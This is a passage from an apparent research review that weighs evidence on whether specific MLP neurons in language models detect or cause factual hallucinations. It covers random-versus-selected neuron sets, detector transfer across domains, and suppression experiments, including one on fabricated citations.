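The correlation result, 19 out of 22, is weaker evidence than it appears. When a neuron and its partner have a correlation of 0.7, each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, so the partner may be a poor substitute. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many unselected neurons have such partners, and they describe their thresholds as rules of thumb.

### How quickly random neurons catch up

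If many neurons carry the signal, a large enough random set should detect errors as well as a selected one. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical questions with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within the best layer, selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300 neurons. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe.

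Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found much the same on open-ended factual questions, using a different way of scoring neurons. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. With several thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better than selected ones in all three models (for example, 0.768 against 0.753 in Llama 3 8B). In sets of 4 to 256, the selected neurons did better on TriviaQA, most clearly in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, the selected neurons never did better than random ones in Qwen2.5 7B.

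Gao and colleagues compared very small sets of neurons, where selection helps most. The neurons they selected did outperform random ones, which shows that some neurons are more informative than others but doesn't show that the rest lack the information.

### Does the signal transfer?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained hallucination detectors in six domains and tested each detector in all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Detectors trained on trivia scored between 0.51 and 0.63 in the other five domains. They conclude that different neurons are associated with hallucination in different domains.

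But the domains also differ in task. Only the trivia set requires the model to state a fact in its own words. The law set involves matching a holding to a case, and the science set consists of school exam questions. The other three tasks are classifying the sentiment of financial news, judging whether an action is wrong, and spotting vulnerable code. Mistakes on these three need not involve a stored fact, so a drop in performance between trivia and code could reflect the change in task as much as the change in knowledge.

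The transfer results suggest that the task matters. Transfer was best between law and science (0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both require structured logical reasoning, but both are also multiple-choice tests.

Some detectors also did much worse than chance. One trained on code in Nemotron 4B had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, which Vaddi and Vaddi interpret as neurons playing opposite roles in the two domains. A simpler possibility is that the detector had learned to recognise which answer the model gave. Suppose a neuron is more active when the model answers "yes", and the model answers "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morals. The neuron's activity would then predict errors on code and correct answers on morals. A predictor given only the model's answer would test this.

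Cavus and colleagues varied the subject matter but not the type of task, as all three of their datasets ask open-ended factual questions. Every detector transferred better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The highest was for a detector trained on trivia and tested on biomedicine. However, they used only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, which makes the two groups easier to separate. An AUROC above chance also didn't guarantee a usable detector. The one trained on biomedicine had an AUROC of 0.626 on trivia, but with its original threshold it did no better than guessing.

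In the medical study, by contrast, Vankadaru and colleagues stayed within one field but used two formats, multiple-choice exams and yes-or-no questions about research papers. The detectors' AUROC, averaged over four models, was 0.77 on the dataset they were trained on, 0.66 on the other dataset with the same format, and 0.55 on datasets with the other format. Changing the format within medicine thus reduced performance about as much as changing the domain did in Vaddi and Vaddi's study. Exams and research papers also cover different material, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of format. Together, the three studies suggest that the detectors depend heavily on the kind of question, but they leave open how much the neurons differ between fields of knowledge.

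### The direction of the effect

If these neurons cause errors, suppressing them should make the model more accurate. Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 questions with five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Normal | Neurons suppressed | Random neurons | Neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the neurons cause errors | – | Higher | Unchanged | Lower |
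| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% | 46.7% |

Suppressing the neurons significantly lowered accuracy in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues take this as support for the original claim that the neurons cause errors, but it counts against that claim, because suppressing such neurons should raise accuracy. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell whether they suppressed the neurons or doubled them, as it might after almost any disturbance.

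The comparison with random neurons doesn't support the claim either. The significance test compares suppression with the normal model, so it can't show that the selected neurons differ from random ones. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the selected neurons were suppressed, and intervening on random neurons accounts for 1.4 of those points. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from suppressing the selected neurons.

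The result does suggest that the selected neurons influence some answers, but removing them could do harm for several reasons. They may support the model's general abilities. Cavus and colleagues did not test this and call it the most important gap. The neurons may also be more active on difficult questions because they help with retrieval, in which case their activity would predict errors even though they make errors less likely. Or suppressing them may make the model more hesitant, as the compliance experiments suggest. The judge that Cavus and colleagues describe marks any reply containing a refusal as wrong, so a model that declined more often could score lower without making more false statements. Separate counts of the answers that changed from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from either to a refusal would help distinguish these explanations.

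Zeroing a neuron removes its normal contribution along with any excess, so the fall in accuracy doesn't rule out that these neurons are too active when the model errs. Setting each neuron to its value from a correct run on the same fact would be a fairer test.

Other intervention studies found little evidence of an effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed the neurons in three models, the rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32), and tripling the neurons' activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Vankadaru and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant advantage for targeted steering in any of them after correcting for multiple tests. Several of these tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

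### A more favourable result on citations

The best evidence for a causal role comes from a study of invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 32B for references on computer science topics and searched for neurons associated with errors in each field of a reference. They made the selection less arbitrary by adding a small squared penalty to the regression's sparse penalty. They also repeated the regression on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. No neuron passed this test when the labels were shuffled. The final lists contained 30 to 224 of the model's 1.8 million neurons.

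They then measured how often each field was correct when they suppressed that field's own neurons, suppressed random ones, or multiplied the field's neurons by four.

| Field | Normal | Neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | Neurons multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
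| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI (digital identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Titles and authors improved under suppression, as the diagnosis predicts, but years and venues got worse, and the identifier hardly changed. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the 6.5-point gain in titles amounts to six or seven references, and the standard error of such a difference is nearly 6 points.

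The random control is also puzzling, because suppressing a few hundred neurons out of 1.8 million should do very little, as Vaddi and Vaddi found, yet here it reduced correct titles by 16 points. The selected neurons look good compared with such a harmful control, but even so the difference across the five fields fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). The amplification effect is large but not specific to titles. Multiplying the title neurons by four also reduced correct authors to zero and correct years to 10.6%, so it probably damaged the model's output in general.

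The experiment would be worth repeating on several thousand references. To make it a test of recall failure, the researchers would also have to show that the model can give the right authors when asked about the paper directly.

### Verdict on each criterion

These studies do not prove that the neurons are necessary or sufficient for hallucination. None of them swapped the neurons' activations between a failing run and a correct run on the same fact. Suppressing the neurons did not improve factual answers in three studies and gave mixed results on citations. The compliance experiments come closest to showing sufficiency, because amplifying the neurons makes a model more likely to accept false premises and misleading text. A simple further check would be to calculate how much each neuron adds to the error margin, since a neuron that causes an error should raise the score of the wrong answer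 relative to the right one.

The diagnosis does best at detecting held-out errors. Small sets of neurons detect errors on new questions of the same kind in many models, and the detectors of Vankadaru and Derogar Odolou and their colleagues did better than the model's own confidence. But none of the studies compares its detector with the subject's popularity as a predictor of errors. Gao and colleagues' method also needs the model's answer, so it cannot predict which questions the model will get wrong.

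No specific repair exists for factual recall. In the citation study, suppressing the title neurons did not lower accuracy in any other field, but suppressing the author neurons reduced the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 69.1%. No study tested whether a repair corrects stored facts while leaving other abilities intact.

Results from different methods consistently show that MLP neurons carry information about errors, but they differ on which neurons matter. The evidence therefore supports the claim that MLP neurons can be used to predict errors, but not the claim that errors can be localised to particular neurons. However, one neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, appeared in three of Cavus and colleagues' lists, covering two datasets and both Gemma models. It is a natural candidate for individual testing, although the two models could be expected to share some neurons because MedGemma is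 a version of Gemma.
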